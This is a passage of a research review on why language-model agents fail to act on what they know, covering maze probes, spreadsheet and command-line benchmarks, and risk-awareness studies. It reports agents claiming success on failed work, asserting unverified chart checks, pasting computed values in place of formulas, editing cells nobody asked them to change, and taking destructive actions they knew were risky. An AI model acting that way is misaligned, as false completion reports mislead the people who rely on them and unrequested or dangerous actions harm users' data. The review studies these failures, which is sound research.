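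For 46 of the 1,276 decisions, the researchers also asked the model six questions about the current state at many points in its reasoning. The model changed its preferred move 682 times, but an answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong in only 14 of those changes. If the model were choosing by working out the facts, we might expect more of the changes to coincide with a corrected mistake about the maze. It switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases. In the other 95, at least one answer was wrong, so misreading may still have played a part.

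In three hand-picked decisions, the agent walked into a wall although the model correctly said, when asked, that the way was blocked. These cases show that this can happen, but not how common it is.

#### Changing the text and changing the activations

Editing the reasoning text strongly affected the model's choice of move. When the researchers gave the model reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 0.60–0.67 to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning and only 0.13–0.17 to the move it had originally made in that maze. Adding one sentence asserting that its second choice was correct made the model switch every time if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases if that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed its preference only 9.6% of the time.

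Editing the activations had much less effect. A trained readout of the activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far could predict fairly well how decided the model was. But pushing those activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from another decision redirected the model in at most 20.8% of cases.

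So activations that are easy to read may be a poor place to control what the model does. This doesn't prove that the model ignores them. The readout measured how settled the model's choice was, and the activations that determine which option it chooses may lie elsewhere. The edits also left the earlier reasoning in place, so the model could still use it when choosing.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the model lacks the information either. In 15 states, the model correctly identified every neighbouring wall when asked, but probes on its activations from the original decision were only 73% to 100% accurate, depending on the direction. The model may have had the information in a form the probes couldn't decode, or it may have worked out the answer only when asked.

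A stronger test would edit whatever the model relies on to answer that there is a wall to its left. If the edit changes both the answer and the move, the same information guides both. If it changes only the answer, even in states where the wall should affect the move, the model's knowledge of the wall has little influence on where it goes. Okcu and colleagues' edits don't test this because they targeted the choice of move rather than a fact about the maze.

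## Spreadsheets and command lines: turning a known method into working operations

In Okcu and colleagues' maze, the agent had only four moves, and "left" always meant one cell to the left. In a spreadsheet, or at a command line, where users type instructions to the computer, an agent can choose the right kind of operation and still apply it to the wrong thing.

A model can explain how to total sales by region with little more than the name of the right function, but to produce the total it also needs the exact cells that hold the data, or the exact path to a file. Its edits change the file, so an address that was correct two steps ago may now point somewhere else. An edit can also alter figures on a sheet the model has never opened. A wrong operation often gives a normal-looking result, so the model has to check its work even when it sees no error.

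### A correct formula over the wrong cells

SUMIFS is a spreadsheet function that adds up the numbers in one range of cells, but only for the rows where another range meets a condition. Suppose a sheet lists six sales:

| Row | Column A: region | Column B: sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | North | 100 |
| 3 | West | 60 |
| 4 | South | 80 |
| 5 | North | 120 |
| 6 | West | 40 |
| 7 | South | 90 |

Cells D2, D3 and D4 contain the names North, South and West. An agent enters a correct formula for North in E2 and copies it down to the two cells below. Spreadsheet programs shift ordinary cell references when a user copies a formula, so each copy covers different rows:

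| Cell | Formula | Result | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2 (North) | =SUMIFS(B2:B7, A2:A7, D2) | 220 | 220 |
| E3 (South) | =SUMIFS(B3:B8, A3:A8, D3) | 170 | 170 |
| E4 (West) | =SUMIFS(B4:B9, A4:A9, D4) | 40 | 100 |

The formula in E4 starts at row 4 and misses the first West sale. The formula in E3 has the same mistake, but the row it misses is a North sale, so its total happens to be correct. The spreadsheet shows no error message, and an agent that checked only the first two totals would find nothing wrong. Dollar signs would have kept the ranges in place: =SUMIFS($B$2:$B$7, $A$2:$A$7, D2).

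An agent that makes this mistake may be able to explain how SUMIFS works and what the dollar signs do. That wouldn't establish a knowing-doing gap, because the agent also needed to know which cells the formula in E4 should cover. To test this, researchers would have to show it the sheet and ask which rows the formula should cover. If it answered "rows 2 to 7" and then entered rows 4 to 9, it would have failed to act on what it knew. If it couldn't answer, the problem would be in how it read the sheet.

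The three spreadsheet benchmarks below don't ask such questions, so on their own they can show only poor execution.

### Right numbers without the formulas

*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can build whole workbooks, using tasks from financial modelling competitions and a training course. In one task, the agent receives a PDF about the purchase of a fictional company. It has to produce three linked financial statements and calculate the investor's return over ten years. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the workbooks for accuracy, formulas and formatting, and agreed with human experts on 92% of 408 judgments.

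The versions of Claude and ChatGPT built for Excel, along with ChatGPT Pro, tended to type in numbers, usually correct ones, where a professional would enter formulas. In a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows, Claude's web version also calculated the results elsewhere and pasted them in.

In the sales example, this would mean typing 220, 170 and 100 into the three cells. The totals would be right until someone corrected a sale, and then they would not update. This matters in finance because managers often change an assumption, such as next year's growth rate, to see how the result changes.

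These agents clearly had a method for calculating the answers. They may not have known that the workbook's users would want live formulas, or they may have known and taken an easier route. Asking the agents what a finished financial model should contain would help distinguish between these explanations.

A wrong method can also produce correct numbers. Claude's web version once had to add up a company's earnings over the last four quarters and used a window that was off by one quarter. The quarterly figures were so similar that the final answers still matched. An automatic comparison of the answers would have passed the workbook, but the grading model detected the error.

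The agents scored lower on harder tasks. The best score was 92.4 out of 100 on easy tasks, which don't require deep financial expertise, and 72.6 on tasks that a recent graduate couldn't do without help from an experienced modeller.

Yen and colleagues also ran some of the same models in different harnesses. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher in their developers' own products than in a harness the researchers built. In the researchers' harness, the leading models had similar scores. Yen and colleagues conclude that performance depends heavily on the harness, more than on the model's raw ability.

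That is plausible for the leading models, but weaker models did clearly worse in the same harness, so the choice of model still matters. A limited harness could also hide real differences between the strong models by holding them all to a similar level. The researchers can't see inside the companies' harnesses, and they acknowledge they can't determine what causes the gap.

### Finding the right cells in a large workbook

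*SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* (2026) contains 321 business tasks written by finance professionals. The average workbook has about 12 sheets, and the average task requires changes to 594 cells. Agents fill in templates, complete financial models, find and repair errors, or make charts. They have 50 turns to run commands, view sheets and submit the finished file.

For all tasks except those involving charts, the researchers report two scores. The first is the share of required changes the agent got right. The second is the share of tasks in which every cell in the workbook was right, including cells the agent should have left alone.

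| Model | Templates: changes right / all cells right | Financial models: changes right / all cells right | Debugging: changes right / all cells right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% / 53% | 90% / 34% | 50% / 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% / 35% | 87% / 33% | 39% / 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% / 29% | 85% / 31% | 42% / 7% |
| GLM-5 | 67% / 18% | 78% / 22% | 29% / 7% |

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored highest overall of the eight models, at 34.9% with charts included. The benchmark has no results for that model's successors.

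The wide gap between the two scores must come from clustered errors, rather than small independent errors compounding over a long procedure. A financial modelling task needs more than 1,100 changes on average. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 34% of the tasks, but it would have completed practically none if it had an independent 90% chance of getting each change right. An agent can fill an entire row with one formula, and one bad reference can spoil every cell that depends on it, so a task involves far fewer separate decisions than cells.

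Debugging has the lowest scores but is the least informative about a knowing-doing gap. The instructions don't say what kind of error the workbook contains or where it is, so an agent can fail simply because it never finds the error.

#### Six failures

The researchers read some of Claude Opus 4.6's failed runs and listed the types of failure they found, then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sort the failures by type. The two most common types were insufficient inspection, where the agent starts editing before it has seen enough of the workbook, and wrong target selection, where it identifies the right action but applies it to the wrong cells. Wrong target selection resembles a knowing-doing gap but differs from one because the agent doesn't know where to apply the action.

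They also describe six individual failures. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to fill in missing rows in a spreadsheet model of a bank. It correctly wrote that book value per share is total equity divided by the number of shares, but its formulas pointed to rows that held something else in this workbook. Only 3 of the 73 cells were correct. It also filled in some empty cells that other formulas had been treating as zero, which broke formulas that had worked before.

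Another task asked for a company's debt-to-equity ratio. The agent copied the debt part of the formula from the row below, which added short-term and long-term borrowings. The answer key includes only long-term borrowings, so in one cell the agent's ratio was about twice the answer key's. Analysts define this ratio in several ways, some of which include short-term debt, so the agent's mistake may have been failing to find out which definition this workbook used.

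The strongest candidate for a knowing-doing gap comes from a debugging task in which some amounts had been counted twice. Claude Opus 4.6 found all three errors but repaired only two. In the third, two lines of the balance sheet drew on the same cell. The agent wrote that it would fix the clear cases first and leave certain "averaging patterns" alone. The researchers think it wrongly grouped the third error with those uncertain cases. If so, the agent no longer considered it an error when choosing what to repair, and so changed its judgment rather than failing to act on it.

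In a task about font colours, the agent correctly noted that the workbook used green for links to other sheets, blue for typed-in values and black for calculations. It then made 13 changes, mostly to formulas that nobody had asked it to touch, and left the wrong colours unfixed. In one of the cells with the wrong colour, it changed the value from −0.3 to 0.3 when it should only have turned the text blue. The agent scored zero even though it could state the rule and had been given the task, because it had judged that these cells weren't clear violations.

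The other two failures involve charts that the agent's software library didn't support. In one, the agent tried three ways of checking its workaround, and none confirmed that the chart was right. It still wrote that the file's contents confirmed all four data series were present.

### How the interface and the request change the result

Uniyal, Singh and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) built a different kind of test from finished workbooks. In *Back to the Future*, they removed formulas, charts, conditional formatting (rules that colour cells according to their values) and pivot tables (summaries that group and total data), then asked models to restore them. Their benchmark, WTM-Bench, has 150 tasks.

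The models wrote code to edit the workbooks using a Python library, Microsoft's Office.js, or VBA, Excel's built-in programming language. The table shows how often each model restored a workbook perfectly from the shortest version of the request.

| Model | Python | Office.js | VBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 19.3% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% | 22.0% | 32.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 13.0% |
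| GPT-5.4 | 20.0% | 14.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 14.4% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 7.3% | 9.3% | 12.6% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did worse with Office.js than with Python, one slightly and the other clearly, although Uniyal and colleagues say that models consistently do better with Office.js and VBA. GPT-5.2 gained 15.6 points from VBA, as much as Claude Opus 4.6. This weakens their suggestion, based on GPT-5.4's small gain from VBA, that Claude models are better at using unfamiliar interfaces.

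They attribute VBA's advantage to its direct commands for Excel's features. For example, VBA can create a pivot table with a single command, while Python needs several steps. But pivot tables can't explain much of the gain, because they make up only 15% of the tasks and no model earned more than 10% partial credit on them, even with VBA.

Claude Opus 4.6 restored nearly twice as many workbooks with VBA as with Python. It had the same general knowledge of spreadsheets in both cases, so many of its failures with Python can't be due to not knowing what the workbook needed. They may still be due to a different gap in knowledge, since a model can know Excel well and the Python library poorly.

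Feedback probably helps too. GPT-5.4 restored 20% of the workbooks with Python when it could see the result of each edit and try again, up to ten times. In an older harness that gave it one attempt and no feedback, it restored 3.3%. The harnesses also differ in other ways, so feedback may not account for the whole difference.

#### Leaving out the details

Each task has three versions of the request. In one example, the most detailed version gives the formula for body mass index (BMI), the cells where the results should go, the heading, the chart type, and the data for each axis. The shortest version asks only for a scatter chart of age and BMI, so the model has to identify that the sheet has no BMI column and work out how to make one.

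Scores fell as the requests got shorter. That would fit a model that can carry out a method when someone spells it out but doesn't work out the missing steps itself. However, the scoring compares the result with the original workbook, and a short request may not contain enough information to reproduce it. For example, someone who asks for a chart of age and BMI might be just as happy with the BMI figures in column F as in column D.

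Among 1,858 failed attempts at the shortest requests with Python, 62% had the wrong shape or left something out, and 26% put the result in the wrong place, though some of those placements may have been acceptable. About 12% had the right shape in the right place but wrong values, so arithmetic was clearly not the main difficulty.

### When an agent sees its own failed command

At a command line, a failed command often returns an error message immediately. The harness adds the command and the error message to the model's context before the next attempt, which ought to make the model less likely to repeat the command.

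Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this assumption on six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The models worked in a simulated office with 12 tools and, in a second test, tried to repair short Python programs. Both tests ran the models' actions and returned an error when one failed, though neither used a real command shell.

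For each test item, Gumaan fixed the situation and wrote a wrong call in advance, for example one with a required detail missing. He then measured how likely the model was to write that call before and after the harness recorded it as a failure. The difference is what he calls the corrective gain:

*G* = log P(call, before the failure) − log P(call, after the failure and its error message)

A positive *G* means that the record of the failure made the failed call less likely. *G* was negative for all six models, with an average of −17.4 for tool calls, or about −1.03 per token. The record therefore made each token of the failed call about e^1.03, or 2.8, times as likely on average.

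To find the cause, Gumaan also recorded the same calls with a neutral reply, which acknowledged the call but didn't say whether it had worked. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the call's log-probability rose by 9.9 with the neutral reply and by another 4.0 with the error message. Across the six models, 83% of the effect came from the call's presence in the record. Gumaan concludes that the models were copying what they saw, which outweighed anything they took from the error. Sinha and colleagues' finding that models make more mistakes after seeing their own wrong sums may have a similar cause.

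It is less clear whether the models knew the call had failed. When Gumaan replaced the error message with one reporting success, the models were often about as likely to repeat the call. Five of the six were no less likely to repeat it after a reported failure than after a reported success. In the program-repair test, real error messages did move the models slightly away from the faulty code, so the models sometimes took in the information. But nobody asked them whether the same call would fail again, so the experiment doesn't establish a knowing-doing gap.

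#### Scripted mistakes and the model's own

The headline result also depends heavily on the model. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases on average. The rate was 27–43% for the three SmolLM2 models and 0–3% for the other three.

Another problem is that the wrong calls came from a script. The models were unlikely to write these calls on their own, so the probability of the calls had a lot of room to rise. There is probably less room with a model's own mistake, because the model has already chosen that call once.

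Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely on 24 tasks, again choosing the most likely token each time. When failures stayed in the record, 31% of the model's failed calls were exact repeats of earlier ones. When the harness deleted each failure, repeats rose to 80%, because the deletion put the model back in the same situation and it usually made the same choice. The paper's title therefore fits the scripted mistakes better than the model's own, which it repeated much less often when they stayed in the record.

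Copying still seems to contribute to the repeats. When the harness described the failure without quoting the call, repeats fell from 31% to 16%, although with so few tasks that difference could be chance. When the harness blocked the model from writing a failed call again, repeats fell to 8%. Neither change increased the number of tasks completed. About 18% of the model's actions were ordinary prose where the harness required a tool call, and preventing repetition doesn't fix that error.

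### Knowing whether the job is done

Frontier models now handle many command-line tasks well. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports that the best systems complete 87.4% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks of the kind done by programmers and system administrators, while the strongest small models complete 28.8%.

Suvarna and colleagues compared two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with a large one, GLM-5.2, and used another language model to classify their failures. All three often repeated steps, didn't follow part of the instructions, or failed to check their work properly. The small models made the same kinds of mistakes as the large one, but made each kind more often.

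Many of the small models' failures were on tasks they could sometimes solve. On an easier set of 100 tasks, Tmax-9B succeeded 55.1% of the time with one attempt but solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. On the same measures, GLM-5.2 went from 72.8% to 92.0%. A model that succeeds once in 32 attempts may have been lucky, so this doesn't show that it knew a reliable method.

The researchers then took 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task and asked the models to pick the one most likely to have succeeded:

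| Who picked the attempt | How often it had succeeded |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% |
| Perfect choice | 85.0% |

Qwen3.5-9B had therefore produced a working solution to 85% of the tasks at least once, but it picked a working one for only 54%. This is almost the reverse of a knowing-doing gap, because the model had done the task but couldn't tell that it had. On one Terminal-Bench task, it succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful. The models could only read the record of each attempt, and they might have done better if they had been able to run their own tests.

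Before starting, each model also estimated its chance of success from the task description. All three were too confident. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On one Terminal-Bench task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

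The researchers summarise the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 and the small models 0.30–0.40. The small models did worse than a model that always answered 50%, which would score at most 0.25.

These tests compare what a model believes about its own work with the quality of that work. They don't check whether the model knows how to do the task, so they can't show that it fails to use that knowledge. They do identify a weakness that leaves other mistakes uncorrected, because an agent that wrongly believes it has finished will not go back and fix them. Larger models show the same weakness on WTM-Bench. When an attempt had failed almost completely, Claude models still claimed to have finished in 80.7% of cases and GPT models in 43.2%.

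### Knowing that an action is dangerous

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the only study here that tests knowledge and action on the same items. It starts with the example of a command that deletes everything on a computer's disk. Language models readily say that running the command is dangerous, but an agent may still do something equally destructive during a task.

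The researchers ran agents in an environment where a language model simulates the tools, so no real files or accounts were at risk. They kept 328 records in which an agent had done something risky and turned each one into three tests:

- **Knowledge.** The model reads a short description and says whether the action is risky. For example, a user's disk is nearly full and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.
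- **Identification.** The model reads the full record, including the instructions, tool calls and results, and says whether it contains a risk.
- **Execution.** The model takes over just before the risky action and continues the task. It passes only if another language model gives its behaviour the highest of four safety ratings.

The table gives the pass rates for seven of the nine models. The last column shows the results of repeating the execution test with detailed safety instructions in the prompt.

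| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% |

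Tang and colleagues don't report how often a model identified the risk in a record and still acted unsafely, but their averages set a minimum. GPT-4o identified the risk in 81.1% of the records and acted safely in 9.1%. Even if it identified the risk in every record where it acted safely, it still recognised the risk when asked but acted unsafely in 72% of the records. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the minimum is almost 73%. On this evidence, writing a long rationale didn't close the gap.

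#### How much the risk tests prove

The knowledge scores probably overstate what the models know. As in the BALROG quiz, a model that always warned of danger would get full marks, because every item describes something risky. The identification test has the same problem, although its lower scores show that the models didn't simply say "yes" every time.

The execution scores are also lower than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers chose situations in which an agent had already gone wrong, so a pass rate of 9.1% doesn't mean GPT-4o acts dangerously nine times out of ten. The strict pass mark lowers the scores further, but most failures were not near misses, since the models' average safety ratings ranged from about 0.8 to 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 3.

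As with the NetHack quiz and the game, the tests also differ in their cues. The identification test includes a direct question about risk, but during execution the model has to consider risk unprompted, which may explain much of the drop.

The results with safety instructions fit this explanation. DeepSeek-R1's pass rate rose from 15.6% to 69.2%, and GPT-4o's from 9.1% to 53.6%. The agents' average helpfulness ratings also rose, so they weren't passing merely by refusing to act. But the instructions set out how an agent should behave as well as reminding the models of what they knew, and a model may know that deleting files is risky without knowing that the user would rather be asked first.

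Tang and colleagues got a larger improvement by having a second copy of the same model review each proposed action before the agent carried it out. The reviewer read a short summary of the situation, much like the descriptions in the knowledge test, and could send the action back with criticism. Across eight models, the average pass rate rose from 14% to 69%. This shows that the models could often use their knowledge of risk to change what the agent did if the harness prompted them to judge the action separately.

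The newest model in the study dates from early 2025, so the results don't show how large this gap is in current models. A repeat of the study should also include safe actions and penalize an agent that asks permission for every harmless step.

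## What models learn from text about tasks and from records of tasks being done

The knowing-doing gap may come from the training data. The web has many manuals, tutorials, forum answers and finished products, such as completed spreadsheets and working programs, but far fewer records of someone looking at a situation, trying something, seeing it fail and correcting it. A model may therefore have learned about commands mostly from descriptions of them, which could explain why it calls a command dangerous when asked and then does something just as destructive during a task.

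If this explanation is right, models should be able to explain almost any task that people have written about, but carry out well only the tasks for which their training included trajectories. The second part depends on trajectories teaching only the tasks they record. If they also teach general skills of acting, such as exploring, tracking the state and recovering from mistakes, a model could do well at tasks that nobody recorded.

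### What the web leaves out

Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) write in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that pretraining data, such as the data for NVIDIA's own Nemotron models, usually contain almost no agent interactions. Length is part of the problem, because developers usually pretrain on passages of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, while the history of a software project can run to hundreds of thousands.

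A finished product also leaves out most of the work behind it. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) gives software repair as an example. A code repository can link a bug report to the files that someone edited, but only a trajectory includes the tool outputs and failed attempts that led to the edit.

*Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) sampled about 250,000 passages and found that ordinary text contains goals, descriptions of tools and step-by-step workflows, which a model can rewrite as trajectories. But tutorials usually leave out the state before each step and the result of a wrong step.

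Records of people learning by trial and error are rarer still. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (October 2026), Liu, Warrier and colleagues presented what they call the first dataset of people discovering how new environments work, with 144 recordings from 64 participants. For some tasks, however, plenty of records exist. Paglieri and colleagues built their NetHack progress measure from records of human games, though it is an open question whether any developer trained on such records.

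Tool use offers a possible example of thin coverage. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 made errors in 13.5% of tool calls when users wrote in English and 28.5% when they wrote in Chinese. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the rate rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and picked the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the tool expected English. This is consistent with a model having read a lot of Chinese but seen few tool calls that start from a Chinese request. A tool description that didn't say which language to use would also cause this error.

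### Which documents a model draws on when it reasons

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) traced models' answers back to pretraining documents and found evidence that a model can learn to carry out a procedure by reading. This contradicts the simplest form of the explanation, which implies that it can't.

Two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, each received 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is. Another 40 questions tested simple maths, such as two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line, or solving a linear equation.

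The exact way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it, retrain the model and see whether the answer becomes less likely. That is far too expensive to do for millions of documents, so the researchers estimated the effect with an influence function:

influence(*x*) = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, θ)

θ is the model's parameters, *L*(*x*, θ) is the model's prediction error on document *x*, and *f* measures how likely the model is to write the answer. The gradient ∇*L* gives the direction in which training on the document would push the parameters. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error, and its inverse estimates how far the parameters would move, given the rest of the training data. Multiplying by ∇*f* converts that movement into a change in the likelihood of the answer.

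The researchers scored the influence of 5 million documents for every question. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For maths questions, it appeared only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one, even though answers to many of the arithmetic steps existed elsewhere among the 5 million.

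Documents that influenced a model's answer to one slope question tended to influence its answers to other slope questions with different numbers. For the larger model, the 100 most influential documents for every slope question included at least one that gave the method as code or as a formula. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a procedure from documents that describe or apply it, rather than looking up answers.

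So models can learn to do some things from text. But maths is an unusually favourable case, because a written solution shows every intermediate result, so it is already a record of the task being done, whereas a NetHack guide is very different from a record of a game. The study also doesn't separate documents that explain a method from documents that work through an example, which is the distinction that matters here.

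The researchers also chose kinds of maths that the models got right at least 80% of the time, so the results do little to explain why execution fails. They examined only a small sample of the pretraining data and left out fine-tuning, the later training on example responses. A 2026 study, *Procedural Pretraining*, found that models learn better from language, code and maths if they first train on abstract procedural data, which again suggests that practice with procedures contributes something that facts don't.

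### Facts that a model can recall but not use

A model can learn a fact perfectly and still be unable to use it to answer a slightly different question. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, call this the knowing-using gap.

One study fine-tuned small models on facts they hadn't known, taken from biomedical and academic databases. For example, a model might learn that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3, then be asked which drug targets proteins expressed in the embryo. Six models recalled over 97% of the individual facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of these two-step questions.

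The researchers used a form of activation patching to find out where the information was. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the next layer updates. Patching replaces one activation with another and lets the model continue from there.

In the version that Dai and colleagues call self-patching, both activations come from the same model. They replace the activation for the word "embryo" at one layer with the activation for "embryo" from another layer, then check whether the model now answers correctly. The patch adds no new facts, so if it works, the model already held the information it needed but not at a layer where it could use it. They test every pair of layers after each pass through the training data.

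The table shows the share of two-step biomedical questions that three Qwen2.5 models answered correctly after fine-tuning.

| Model | No help | Written reasoning | Patch from an unrelated fact | Self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| 3B | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| 7B | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

The patches that worked best moved information from early or late layers into the middle ones, where the model seems to combine facts. Dai and colleagues think fine-tuning stores a fact wherever that is easiest. Once the model answers the training question correctly, its error is close to zero, so further training does little to move the fact to where other computations could use it.

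They then added a term to the training objective that pulls a middle layer's activation towards a later layer's. Accuracy on two-step questions nearly doubled in two Qwen2.5 models and rose by about a fifth in two Llama models, which supports their account.

The self-patching figures are upper limits, because they use the layers that turned out to work best. Moving a late activation back to a middle layer also sends it through the layers in between a second time, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. Extra computation can't explain all of the gain, since patches from early layers, which skip some computation, worked too.

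In this study, using a fact means answering another question rather than taking an action. These models also learned each fact from a direct question, whereas GPT-4o was probably trained on the rule about rotten food in many forms. The study therefore shows one way a model can recall a fact without being able to use it, but it doesn't show that this causes the failures in NetHack. Writing out its reasoning also tripled the largest model's score, bringing it within about 11 points of self-patching, so for that model at least, much of the information was available without patching.

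The form of the prompt can matter as much. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a small model, Pythia-1.4B, learned facts written as statements. When the prompt was a list, the model produced only 4.0% of the facts it got right when the prompt was a statement. Rewriting the end of the prompt raised this to 99.5%.

### Adding the missing records

If models lack trajectories, developers can try to supply them. But *REDSearcher* (2026) reports that producing them by hand or in real environments is prohibitively expensive, and *IQuest-Q1* (2026) notes that existing trajectories cover only a limited set of tasks. Most projects therefore generate them with other models. The results can include many failures. For example, *daVinci-Dev* (2026) has about 55,500 attempts at software tasks that failed their tests and 18,500 that passed.

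At Alibaba, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on about 300 billion more tokens before fine-tuning it as a research agent. They made the data in two ways:

- **Plans from facts.** A language model turns facts from the web into questions, then writes a plan and a first action for each question. Nobody runs the action. Another model filters out bad plans, which raised the share of correct ones from 50% to 82%.
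- **Choices from trajectories.** At each step of an existing trajectory, a language model writes several alternative actions. The training text lists all of them, states which one the agent chose, and gives the real result. It ends by saying whether the attempt succeeded.

The researchers then fine-tuned both the original model and the further-trained one on each of three sets of examples. Across the three sets, the extra training raised English scores on BrowseComp, a difficult web-search test, by 4.5 to 14.3 points, and scores on GAIA, a more general test for assistants, by 1.0 to 5.8 points.

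It is less clear that recorded experience caused the improvement. In a smaller comparison, plans alone raised the English BrowseComp score from 26.9% to 31.4%. Adding the data made from trajectories left that score unchanged but raised the score on the Chinese version by 3.1 points. Most of the gain therefore came from text that didn't show the results of any actions. The original model also didn't get a matching amount of extra training, so training on more text may itself have helped.

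Singhal and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They trained one copy of a Nemotron model on 100 billion extra tokens, mostly software repositories, proposed code changes and their discussions. A second copy received a mixture that also included agent trajectories, which made up about a tenth of the total. Both copies, and a third with no extra training, then received the same fine-tuning. SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix reported problems in real software.

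| Extra training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Without trajectories | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| With trajectories | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

This is the most direct support for the training-data explanation. A large amount of text about finished work barely helped, while a small share of trajectories added 2.5 to 6.6 points. The larger figure is less certain because Terminal-Bench scores are noisy. The earlier exposure made a difference even though all three copies also saw agent examples during fine-tuning.

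The trajectories covered software engineering and command-line work, as the tests did, but the researchers removed material that overlapped with the test problems. The model therefore improved on new problems of a familiar kind. It also improved with every harness they tried, which suggests that it had learned more than the format of one set of tools.

Trajectories don't replace other data. *ZGCM-1* (2026) found that fine-tuning on agent data alone produced worse agents than fine-tuning that mixed in general instructions.

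None of these studies tested whether the models could describe how to do the tasks. If the explanation is right, training on trajectories should improve execution much more than it improves description. But a higher test score could also come from new declarative knowledge, since a record of someone repairing a program also contains facts about programs.

### Practice on generated tasks

Developers can let a model produce its own records of work instead of giving it records from other agents. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes command-line tasks without human help. A language model invents a task, such as summarising a log file, builds a small simulated computer with the necessary files, and writes a hidden test of the result. OpenAI's o3 then attempts the task 16 times, and the system discards the task if every attempt fails.

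This produced 3,255 tasks. The researchers used them to fine-tune three small models with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 if the hidden test passed and 0 otherwise. The table shows success rates before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | New tasks from the same system | OpenThinker tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 1.0% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
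| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 3.9% → 8.5% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, already fine-tuned on trajectories | 42.6% → 59.0% | 9.7% → 10.2% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

The gains on Terminal-Bench, which Gandhi and colleagues call substantial, are large relative to the starting scores, but 6.7% of the benchmark's 89 tasks is about six tasks. Qwen2.5 7B gained almost 43 points on tasks from the same generator and about one on Terminal-Bench. It seems to have learned mostly how to do that kind of task, rather than a general skill of acting.

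Alternatively, Terminal-Bench may be too hard for models of this size to show how far their practice carries over. Of the tasks that the best model never solved, 39% involved repeating the same commands in a loop, which is a failure of acting. But in 49% the model stopped early with a wrong solution, often in specialised fields such as bioinformatics where it lacked the knowledge. A model could have become better at acting in general and still have failed those tasks.

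### Games that no model had seen

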